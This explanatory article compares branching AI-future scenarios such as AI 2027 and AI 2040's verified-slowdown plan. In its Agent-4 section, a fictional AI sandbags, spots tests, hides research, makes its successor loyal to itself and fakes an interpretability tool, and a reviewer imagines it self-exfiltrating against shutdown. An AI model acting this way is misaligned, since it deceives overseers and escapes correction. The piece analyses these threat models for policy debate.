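# Branching scenarios for the future of AI and plans for a verified slowdown

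## What branching AI scenarios are

A branching AI scenario is a detailed, dated story about the future of artificial intelligence that splits into two or more continuations. Governments, think tanks and research groups write such stories because machines that outperform people at most or all mental work would have no close precedent to extrapolate from. The two fullest examples come from a small American nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between American and Chinese AI programmes and has two endings. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, followed fifteen months later and describes the two countries striking a deal to delay the most powerful systems until 2040. The deal is a verified slowdown, an agreement to develop AI more slowly, with checks that let each party detect cheating without trusting the other.

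### Forecasts, explorations and recommendations

Two scenarios can have the same dates, charts and invented company names and still make different kinds of claims. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. An exploratory scenario is a claim only about what could happen, and it usually comes in a set so that readers can prepare for several futures. A recommendation told as a story is a claim about what should happen, and it shows somebody doing it.

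*AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy". In the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario, its authors add that they hope the events they depict never happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that at each point in the story the team wrote down its best guess at what would most likely happen next.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) is exploratory, so it can't be scored as right or wrong like a forecast. The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, to help policymakers prepare for AI's risks and opportunities under uncertainty, and published it in 2025. AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had meanwhile changed so much that the office made a new set, so exploratory scenarios can evidently become outdated.

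*AI 2040* is a recommendation. "It's what we think should happen, not what will happen," the AI Futures Project wrote when it launched the plan, though the group also thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

*AI 2027*'s claim to be a best guess applies mainly to its race ending, which was written first and without steering towards any particular outcome. The slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful path as well. It was harder to write because it had to reach a good result from a bad starting position.

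*AI 2040* is a recommendation that also contains predictions. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to its successor, explains that the scenario stipulates that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have reason to. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, an explainer from a Japanese consultancy, reports that *AI 2040* presents carrying out Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. Much of the document is therefore a conditional forecast of what would happen if the United States carried out the plan, and a reader can fully share the plan's goal and still think the forecast is wrong.

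### Trunks, branch points and decision points

In an invented example, the rains over a river town grow heavier between 2027 and 2029, and an engineer tells the town council that the levee is weak. Every version of the story shares this stretch, which is called the trunk. The story splits in two at a branch point in the spring of 2030, when a storm either hits the town or passes to the north. If the storm misses, the story splits again in the autumn, when the council votes either to raise the levee or to move the lower streets uphill. The vote is a decision point, meaning a branch point where a named actor's choice, rather than chance, settles which branch follows.

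The advice a reader can take from a scenario depends on whether it branches on a choice or on an event outside anyone's control. Both branches of the council's vote start from the same facts, so a reader can compare the results of the two choices. The council cannot choose the weather, so it can only prepare for each outcome. The shared trunk can also be wrong. If the engineer was mistaken about the levee, every branch contains the same error, however carefully the author worked out the rest.

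*AI 2040* follows a single storyline until 2029, when the American government chooses among five strategies: a verified slowdown with China (Plan A), sabotage of China (B), using the American lead to work on safety (C), racing (D) or shutting down frontier development (S). One author wrote in the AI Futures Project's launch thread that he gave the shorter branches less detail and ended them without a definite outcome.

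### Basic concepts

A modern AI system is an artificial neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. **Training** creates or changes a model by setting those numbers. Developers first train the network to predict vast quantities of text, then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. **Inference** is running a finished model to answer requests. Training and inference can overlap. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, retrains one of its models daily on data from the previous day's version, so training never really finishes.

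Both activities use computing power, or compute. Developers measure it in FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that a program performs. The AI Futures Project estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because chips differ in power, comparing companies or countries requires a common unit. The scenarios use the **H100-equivalent**, the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia makes for data centres. In a projection of China's chip supply, the notes to *AI 2027* count 60,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s as 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.5 each, and two million of Huawei's 910Cs as 800,000, or 0.4 each.

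The same notes give an H100's speed as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, of which a developer gets about 40 per cent in practice. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take about 1,600 years on one chip and a little over three weeks on 25,000. Frontier training therefore happens in large buildings that are full of specialised chips and use a lot of power, and plans for a slowdown start from those buildings.

**Automated AI research** means AI systems doing the work that improves AI, such as designing experiments, writing code, running tests and reading the results. AI progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better algorithms, which get more performance out of the same compute. *AI 2027* credits each with about half of the progress, and measures automation by a "progress multiplier" on the algorithmic half. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one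 week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them. Compute keeps growing at its old pace, so total progress speeds up by less. In the notes to *AI 2027*, a fourfold gain in algorithmic progress becomes a roughly twofold gain overall.

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each improvement can speed up the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call the burst of very fast progress that might result an **intelligence explosion**. Kokotajlo conceded to Lawfare that nobody knows how fast it would go. He added that AIs already write huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that neither company has fully automated its research. An intelligence explosion could also be short. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which the compute needed to train a GPT-4-class model has been halving every year, and automation then makes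 algorithmic research 100 times faster. The compute needed would then halve every 3.65 days. But if ordinary research would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years, the accelerated research would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days. "Explosion" here therefore means years of progress in weeks and does not require endless growth.

The scenarios usually lead to **superintelligence**, AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task and also faster and cheaper. This is a much stronger condition than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kokotajlo calls a deliberately vague term for a single system that can do a wide range of tasks. Some people say AGI already exists, but Kokotajlo says superintelligence definitely does not. Companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence.

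**Alignment** is the work of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. A developer can write down the desired rules (OpenAI calls its document a Spec, Anthropic a constitution) and train a model on them, but has no reliable way to look inside the network and confirm that the training worked. A model that behaves well in every test may have absorbed the rules, may be following them for now as a means to some other goal, or may depart from them in situations unlike those in its training. Developers cannot distinguish these cases from tests alone. This is the main reason the authors fear an intelligence explosion, which would leave people a few months to find out which kind of model they had built, while the models kept changing.

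### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to Plan A

Kokotajlo started this line of scenarios alone in August 2021, when he posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast covering 2022 to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", he wrote in an introduction that a user named Manuel later reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum. His team says the post, written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and the practice of having models reason step by step in writing. Kokotajlo went on to work on scenario planning at OpenAI.

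*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025 and runs to about 50 pages. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in an engaging style. The authors offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario, because they wanted debate as well as accuracy. The scenario reached a larger audience than they expected. Axios' *First look* at its successor reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

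*AI 2040: Plan A* followed on 9 July 2026, with a 90-page PDF and more than a dozen supplements. Of its six authors, Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, according to Hamamoto. Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo returned, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt were new. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan addresses a ranked list of problems: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with bioweapons. The common remedy is delay, which gives society more time to work on all of them.

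Kokotajlo defends writing Plan A as a story, rather than as a shorter policy paper, because it allows "scenario scrutiny". This means testing a policy by writing a detailed, believable story in which somebody carries it out, and noting where the story fails. He thinks many ambitious plans for AI fail this test. Alexander recalls a more modest purpose, which was to set a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it would turn out as well. Neither purpose requires the government to take the advice, and Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending the right thing is worthwhile even if the audience probably won't listen.

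### Why 2027 became 2030

In *AI 2027*, companies fully automate AI research in 2027. In *AI 2040*, they would have done so in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. The dates differ mostly because each began as a different lead author's median, the year by which he thought there was a roughly even chance of it happening. According to Hamamoto, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing the first scenario, and 2030 was Larsen's when work on Plan A began. The group is unsure of the date and wants its scenarios spread across the plausible range. Its forecasts moved earlier during the writing of Plan A. In an update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported shorter timelines than three months before, with Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a milestone on the way to fully automated research, moving earlier from late 2029.

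*AI 2027*'s authors have never agreed on when AGI will arrive. When they finished the scenario, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The scenario therefore moved faster than most of the team's median forecasts. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consistently give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think it 60 per cent likely that the date falls after 2028, because the later possibilities are spread thinly over decades.

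In Plan A, the disagreement is reversed. Its default year is Larsen's central guess, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 was "a bit of a long timeline scenario" for him. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising another interview with him from August 2026, give his median for full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. If he is right, Plan A gives the American government at least a year too much time to decide.

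### The exercises side by side

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also wrote exploratory scenarios. The five core ones are built around two questions: whether automated research drives AI forward quickly or progress levels off, and whether a few actors or many control development. CFG worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025, when it stopped updating the text for new events.

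| Exercise | Maker and date | Futures | What separates them | Does a slowdown appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Two endings | Whether the race goes on | Yes, in one ending |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | One full storyline, four shorter branches | The US choice of strategy in 2029 | Yes, a verified one in Plan A; Plan S is a shutdown |
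| Advanced AI scenarios | CFG, April 2025 | Five core scenarios, ten endings | Speed of progress; concentration of control | Progress levels off in the gradual scenarios |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science, June 2026 | A set for the year 2030 | How present uncertainties about AI turn out | The declared aim is preparation, not a change of pace |

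## How parallel futures are built

Scenario writers build parallel futures in two main ways. Some write a single storyline and then split it into branches, as the AI Futures Project did for both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Others, including CFG, list the biggest uncertainties, combine their possible outcomes, and write a separate story for each combination they want to explore.

### Writing the trunk of *AI 2027*

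Kokotajlo and his co-authors began in the present and asked what would happen next. They wrote an answer for the months up to mid-2025, asked the same question about the following period, and continued until the story ended. Then they discarded the draft and started over, which they did many times, according to the AI Futures Project, before they had a version they found plausible. The rewriting matters because a writer working forwards cannot see where an early guess leads until the later chapters exist. For instance, a guess about how many chips China can smuggle in 2026 limits how close behind China can be a year later.

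The AI Futures Project used trend lines, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play governments and companies) and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical AI work. For 2025 and 2026, the team mainly extended straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the AIs in the story do much of the research themselves, so the team used its judgement to bend the lines upwards. During that year, the AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task. A year is roughly the team's median guess for how long this would take, but they find it plausible that it would go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

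The AI Futures Project writes in the notes on its tabletop exercise that April 2027, when the exercise starts, is the last month of the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Until then, it thinks, governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way, and no AI company is likely to have security good enough to keep China out. Afterwards, governments start to consider extreme moves. The story splits six months later, in October 2027, so both endings continue from one guess among many. The project says it explored many other branches while writing. It invites readers to write their own, starting wherever they think the story first goes wrong, and David Abecassis, who had commented on early drafts, wrote one.

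### The case against Agent-4

By September 2027 OpenBrain, the story's leading American company, has a model called Agent-4. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival, is two months behind.

Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It also rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it could not distinguish honest answers from answers that looked honest. The AI 2027 scenario supposes that a model trained like this would end up with aims of its own, roughly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Agent-4 plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules.

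OpenBrain's safety researchers find several signs of this.

- **Noise.** Random disturbances to a neural network should make it worse at its work. When testers add noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. A likely explanation is that Agent-4 was holding back on those tasks, and that the noise disrupted the holding back more than it disrupted the skill.
- **Probes.** These are detectors that researchers train to recognise patterns of internal activity associated with bad behaviour. They keep picking up deception and AI takeover in Agent-4's thinking. An AI that works on alignment has to think about such topics, but the probes also fire when Agent-4 is busy with something else. They are also known to give false alarms.
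- **Model organisms.** The team deliberately builds misaligned models and tries to detect and fix them with its usual methods. The methods are not reliable. This shows that Agent-4 could be misaligned without anyone knowing, but it doesn't show that it is.

Ordinary tests find nothing, because they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work and Agent-4 can tell when it is being tested. The case against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's leaders treat it as such until a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, also worried about how powerful OpenBrain has become, puts several government employees on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leadership.

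The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that if it is misaligned, continuing to trust it could end in an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that America would lose its two-month lead by slowing down, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise of giving Agent-4 extra safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

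The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess in one branch, and 6–4 to continue in the other. If the committee has the same ten voters both times, only two people need to change their minds to produce the other ending. In the story, public pressure and the members' own fears lead to the vote for a slowdown, but both appear before the story branches, so they apply equally when the committee votes to continue. The story gives no reason for the different result, which is reasonable in a decision point.

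The part of the scenario that both endings share includes a large piece of luck, which is that people catch Agent-4. In its notes to the scenario, the AI Futures Project considers it "very plausible" that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, which is already somewhat superhuman at the relevant skills. Without the discovery, there would have been no memo, committee or vote. Both endings, including the one in which humanity dies out, therefore depend on people getting a warning.

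### Two endings

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs without fixing the underlying problem. In November Agent-4 completes Agent-5, which it has given the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans. It arranges for the committee to see evidence of its reliability, including a fake interpretability tool that gives correct results in every test case but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that it makes no sense to stop while winning, and he agrees.

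In the AI Futures Project's scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029, the same AIs propose peace, and both countries agree to replace them with Consensus-1, a successor the two AIs design together. Consensus-1 supposedly wants everyone to flourish, but it actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

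If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had been coordinating. The copies then have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask them all the same questions about their earlier research. The versions all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict each other when the researchers ask for details. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of reading a network's internal workings, and had hidden the solution to use it on Agent-5. This finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

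Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but its overseers can read its reasoning and would notice a plot. They try different training methods and check which of the Spec's rules the model has absorbed. This produces Safer-2, which is aligned and has readable reasoning. Safer-2 then helps people supervise Safer-3, whose reasoning they cannot read themselves, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. By then AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that the system is safe. The human researchers know that if they made a mistake, they will find out too late. Some beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind.

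In this branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the American government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five trailing companies in November 2027 and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Talks with China fail in December and succeed the following July, when the two countries' AIs work out a treaty. In 2030 a bloodless coup brings democracy to China, and other countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the Oversight Committee gives up its power over the AIs or uses it to end democracy, because it finds both plausible.

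Despite their names, the race and slowdown endings differ little in speed. OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027 if it races and in April 2028 if it slows down. In the slowdown ending, one company goes back to a weaker model on its own while China carries on, whereas Plan A proposes a verified slowdown. In both endings, China's AI is misaligned and negotiates with its American counterpart over a joint successor. In the scenario, humanity's survival depends mainly on whether the American AI is aligned, and the committee's vote to slow down gives OpenBrain about four more months to work on alignment.

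### Writing the hopeful ending

The team used a different method for the slowdown ending. It started from the same branch point, asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control, and wrote several versions. In effect, it chose the outcome first and then looked for the most believable way to reach it. If the team did this well, the ending describes a likely way for things to go right, assuming they do. The story contains no estimate of how likely they are to go right.

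They write that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and depends on luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles. They prefer the committee's choice to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in that branch and don't think anyone should aim for it. They think many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. They would like those companies to write their own scenarios of what they expect, even if only ten pages long.

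Max Harms finds the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* even less realistic than its authors do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published his review, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, but he wrote it in his own name. Harms admires the project and regards the race ending as its only realistic path. He writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and that people should treat it as an exercise in hope.

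One of Harms's reasons is that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*. The scenario is public, so an AI trained on the internet would know that a committee might vote to shut it down. Harms expects such an AI to copy itself out of its data centre as a precaution and to set up something that goes off if its owners stop it. The AI Futures Project had considered an escape but thought it less likely, since someone would eventually notice and the AI already had a good chance of getting what it wanted by staying put. The group adds that it could be wrong. The objection applies to more than the slowdown ending, because the vote matters much less, whichever way it goes, if Agent-4 has copies elsewhere before the committee meets.

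Harms also doubts that people would behave as they do in the story. He thinks national leaders who are used to managing humans would see a misaligned AI as a management problem and ask for better oversight, when they need a fundamentally different kind of mind. He expects a country that goes back to weaker models to fall behind the other. If both countries paused, he thinks people who wanted to go faster would take the models abroad. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get. He also finds the calm American election in the slowdown ending unbelievable.

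Harms's technical objection is to how OpenBrain gets from Safer-1 to Safer-2. He approves of making a model reason in English and of not training it to make the reasoning look nice. But he warns that developers who select hard for models that *seem* safe are back to using what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". If they keep the training methods that lead to innocent-looking reasoning, they may get an innocent model or one that has learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning, and they could no longer rely on the reasoning to tell which.

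In his review, Harms also calls the scenario as a whole unrealistically smooth. A terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan or a surprising new law might each be unlikely, but something of the kind will probably happen, and he thinks such events can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. A writer who always picks the most plausible next step leaves them all out. Harms also disagrees with giving OpenBrain, the leading company in *AI 2027*, a lead of three to nine months over its competitors. He expects several companies to stay close together because researchers change jobs, gossip at parties and publish results, and because of spying.

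This last disagreement matters for the branch point, where the committee can trade speed for safety only because OpenBrain has no close American rival. If another American company were a few weeks behind, halting Agent-4 would put that company in front. In the slowdown ending, the President deals with this by shutting down the rivals, but he does so a month after the vote and with their leaders' cooperation. The ending is better evidence of how much would have to go right than of what a vote for caution would achieve. Agent-4 has to stay where it is, its lies have to be inconsistent, rival companies have to give in, and the new training method has to work within about three months.

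### The 2028 campaign in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* moves the fork from a company committee to a presidential election, so the story before the fork has to make AI important enough to dominate a campaign. SmarterX, a company whose founder discussed the scenario on his podcast, highlights two of the figures that establish this importance. In the story's 2027, millions of AI agents work alongside 165 million American workers, and in its 2028, data centres cost twice as much as the entire American military. Journalists and voters keep asking both candidates what they will do about AI, and the candidates respond with increasingly dramatic ideas.

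A flowchart of four yes-or-no questions sorts the candidates' options into the five plans that begin in 2029. A president who stops frontier development follows Plan S, and one who continues but seeks a deal with China follows Plan A. Without a deal, he has to decide whether to sabotage China (Plan B) and, if not, whether to use the lead to work on safety (Plan C) or race (Plan D).

This arrangement makes the plans easy to remember and to present to a politician, but it also makes them look more separate than they are. A president could sabotage Chinese data centres and spend the extra time on safety. He could also seek a deal, fail to get one, and have to choose again. Some options are missing. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the government doesn't simply take over the AI companies in any of the branches. He thought a takeover was likely,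 since the companies are unpopular and the candidate with the simplest solution tends to win. The project must have known of the idea, since the President does something close to it in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Because the four side branches are short and open-ended, a reader can compare how the five plans begin, but not how they end. Only Plan A gets a full story. Larsen told Axios that Plan A would spread the arrival of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. The reader sees ten years of consequences, with problems arising and people solving them. This detail may make Plan A look more realistic than it is, because people tend to believe a vivid story. It may also make Plan A look worse, because critics can attack every detail of it, while the later years of the other plans are unwritten.

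The assumptions may also be uneven, since good American choices are a premise of Plan A. To compare Plan A fairly with racing or sabotage, a reader would have to know how each plan does under an equally sensible government and under a careless one. Otherwise the comparison mixes up the quality of the plan with the quality of the people carrying it out. The two endings of *AI 2027* are easier to compare because both run to 2030 in similar detail, though only one had to end well.

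A trunk can also split on something nobody chooses. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, posted on the forum LessWrong, has a much slower trunk than either of the AI Futures Project's scenarios. AI becomes the top social issue in the early 2030s, with unemployment at 7 to 8 per cent, and China learns to make advanced chips with its own machines. In 2032 a company builds an AI that codes better than the best humans, a milestone that OpenBrain reaches in March 2027. The story then branches on how fast AI improves from there, which a government can only prepare for.

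### Combining assumptions

CFG's researchers started with a set of parameters rather than a single storyline. These were the uncertain features of the future that they expected to matter most, and they listed the values each one could take. They then used morphological analysis, a technique the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. The analyst forms every possible combination of values and removes the ones that contradict themselves. Each remaining combination outlines a possible future.

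With *n* parameters of *k* values each, there are *kⁿ* combinations, so six parameters with three values each give 3⁶ = 729 possible futures. That is too many to think through carefully, so analysts usually check pairs of values instead. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of values, which makes 135 judgements. When an analyst decides that two values cannot occur together, that rules out every future containing both, which is 81 futures in this example. This method misses some contradictions, because three assumptions can be compatible two at a time but impossible together.

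A consistency check usually leaves far more futures than anyone can write up, so researchers have to choose among them. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a summary of the project for policymakers, the researchers explain that they chose the five scenarios to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible, so that an official could test a policy against very different futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Giving each of the five a 20 per cent chance would be a mistake, because a set chosen for variety will include unlikely futures on purpose and may include only one version of a very likely one.

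CFG used the grid to outline its scenarios. According to CFG, its team, which includes people who had worked on foresight in the EU and elsewhere, drafted and assessed the scenarios with CFG's senior fellows. An independent group of experts in advanced AI then commented in structured feedback sessions. CFG also talked informally to other scenario projects, including the one behind *AI 2027*, so agreement between the two about the dangers would be weaker confirmation than if they had worked without contact.

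In The Plateau, one of the five scenarios, models in 2026 are smarter than before but still make basic reasoning mistakes, and a shortage of data limits progress. AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work instead of getting better at the work. American investment stalls, while Europe builds on open-source models. By 2027 the most interesting systems are small and cheap, run locally, and suit particular languages and communities. In 2029 the story splits into two endings. In A Bright Winter, slower and decentralised AI brings resilience, trust and wide access. The other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, is unhappy, as its title suggests.

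The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) therefore uses both methods. It combines assumptions to get five starting points, then treats each as a short trunk that branches into more than one ending. The endings are useful because a reader who saw only the grid might assume that slow progress and wide access settle whether a future is good. The placement of the finished scenarios is a weakness, since CFG admits that the dimensions it uses are not precisely defined and that the placements are approximate. Two analysts could disagree about whether a world with seven strong AI companies counts as concentrated, and their answers might affect whether they think it contradicts another assumption.

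*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, rates each scenario on a common set of axes. A scenario can fall somewhere in the middle of an axis, and a reader can quickly see how two futures differ. But the ratings are still judgements, and they don't explain how the world reached each scenario. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, wrote two pathways. In one, developers mostly build AI tools that stay under human direction. In the other, development is decentralised and concentrates on defensive technologies. The institute chose both because they seemed desirable, so a reader can learn little from them about what happens if neither comes about.

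### One small example, built both ways

Suppose an analyst picks three parameters with two values each, which makes eight combinations. AI progress is fast or gradual, one developer is far ahead or several are close together, and America and China have an agreement or they don't. The analyst then decides that a close race can't occur with fast progress, because the first company to automate its research would pull away from the others, or with an agreement, because there would be too many programmes to check.

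| Progress | Developers | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One far ahead | Yes | Kept |
| Fast | One far ahead | No | Kept |
| Fast | Several close | Yes | Removed under both rules |
| Fast | Several close | No | Removed: the leader would pull away |
| Gradual | One far ahead | Yes | Kept |
| Gradual | One far ahead | No | Kept |
| Gradual | Several close | Yes | Removed: too many programmes to check |
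| Gradual | Several close | No | Kept |

Each rule removes two futures, with one in common, so five remain. Three of the five have gradual progress, which someone worried about an intelligence explosion might never have thought to write about. But this result depends heavily on the rules, which are easy to forget once the table is finished. Harms, for instance, expects fast progress with several companies close together and no stable agreement. The analyst removed that future with a single judgement, which Harms would reject.

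Suppose a storyteller starts with a trunk in which progress is fast and one American company is far ahead. The American president decides whether to offer China an agreement. If he does, the Chinese leadership decides whether to accept. The story can end with no offer, a refused offer, or an agreement. These three endings cover only the first two rows of the table. The storyteller never considers gradual progress, and she could finish the story without noticing the omission.

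Unlike the analyst, however, she can see that the second row includes two very different situations for a president, the ending with no offer and the ending with a refusal. After a refusal, he knows more about what China wants, and China knows that America is worried. The table also doesn't show the order of events. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the two countries fail to agree in December 2027 and sign a treaty seven months later, so the story begins in the second row and moves to the first.

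The table and the story differ most when somebody wants advice. The story shows that a president can choose only whether to offer an agreement, while the table makes it look as if he could choose whether there is one. Whether he should make the offer depends on how likely China is to accept, and on how much worse a refusal would be than never having asked.

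## Five plans compared at one decision point

In *AI 2040*, an American president chooses a strategy in 2029, about a year before AI systems would take over the programming in AI research. Hamamoto summarised the resulting branches and the authors' estimates of how each plan would turn out, as they stood on 4 October 2026. The AI Futures Project was still correcting its documents in late September, so the estimates could change again.

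### Racing

In Plan D, the president promises light-touch regulation and aims to reach superintelligence before China. The big American companies race one another through the intelligence explosion, which they describe as responsible scaling. Outsiders learn little about the work, because the companies disclose it only through long documents about each model and briefings for officials and auditors.

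An automated coder arrives in early 2030 and makes research on AI software five times as fast as it is today. By the middle of the year, a superhuman AI researcher makes it 25 times as fast. By the end of the year, AIs outperform the top experts in every field, and the speed-up rises from 250 to 2,000 times. Superintelligence follows in early 2031, with a speed-up of 10,000 times. The branch stops there and refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which humanity dies out.

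The authors call Plan D "atrocious". They don't expect companies to keep control of AIs that improve this quickly. Even if the AIs were obedient, a chief executive or president could use them to become a dictator. Other countries would also see the intelligence explosion coming and fear American domination, which could start a world war. The six authors disagree about how likely companies are to lose control of the AIs, and one puts the chance at around 40 per cent.

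In his supplement comparing the plans, Eli Lifland defines Plan D as spending at least 1 per cent of resources on safety and Plan E as spending less than that.

### Spending the lead

Plan C begins with a promise of strong regulation. The president spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let countries like them run their own frontier projects. But China insists on checking compliance itself, and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

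Without a deal, the leading American company reluctantly pauses just before it fully automates its research. Its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20 per cent of their computing power on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. They resume using AI to build better AI. The branch then refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

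The authors think Plan C is better than racing but still bad. They expect the safety teams to be understaffed, hurried and overconfident, and they don't think a few extra months would make up for that. Their estimates of the chance that misaligned AI takes over in this branch vary widely. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70 per cent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20 per cent.

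Lifland also distinguishes Plan C from a variant called C+. In Plan C, the leading company slows down by at least a month without domestic regulation. In C+, the government uses regulation and measures such as export controls to get a slowdown of at least two months. Neither version involves sabotaging China.

Domestic regulation has become more important to the AI Futures Project since it published the scenario. According to Hamamoto, the group wrote in August 2026 that it might be good to regulate American companies first and then try to expand the rules into an international agreement. It argued that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to train their own on and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. It suggested four options:

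- The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally.
- It could require companies to spend, say, 70 per cent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety work that others can see. Together these would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else.
- It could limit which models companies use to automate AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
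- It could set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it.

The group says none of these is as polished as *AI 2040*. In Senate testimony on 30 September, Kokotajlo made a simpler proposal along the same lines. He cited estimates that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10 per cent. A law requiring such a cut could belong to C+ or to the first stage of Plan A, depending on whether the government then negotiated with China.

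### Sabotage

In Plan B, the president announces an American-led coalition. Countries that join and follow its rules get access to frontier AI and a share of the benefits, and countries that refuse become adversaries. The government merges the staff, computing power and algorithms of the major American companies into one project, which the president ultimately controls. Other countries ask how they can check that America is following the rules, but they get no satisfying answer because foreign inspectors in American data centres are again ruled out.

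The two sides begin with cyberattacks and move on to physical sabotage. Hamamoto notes that the story makes neither country the villain, and that each escalates because it fears the other will get there first. By 2031, the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.

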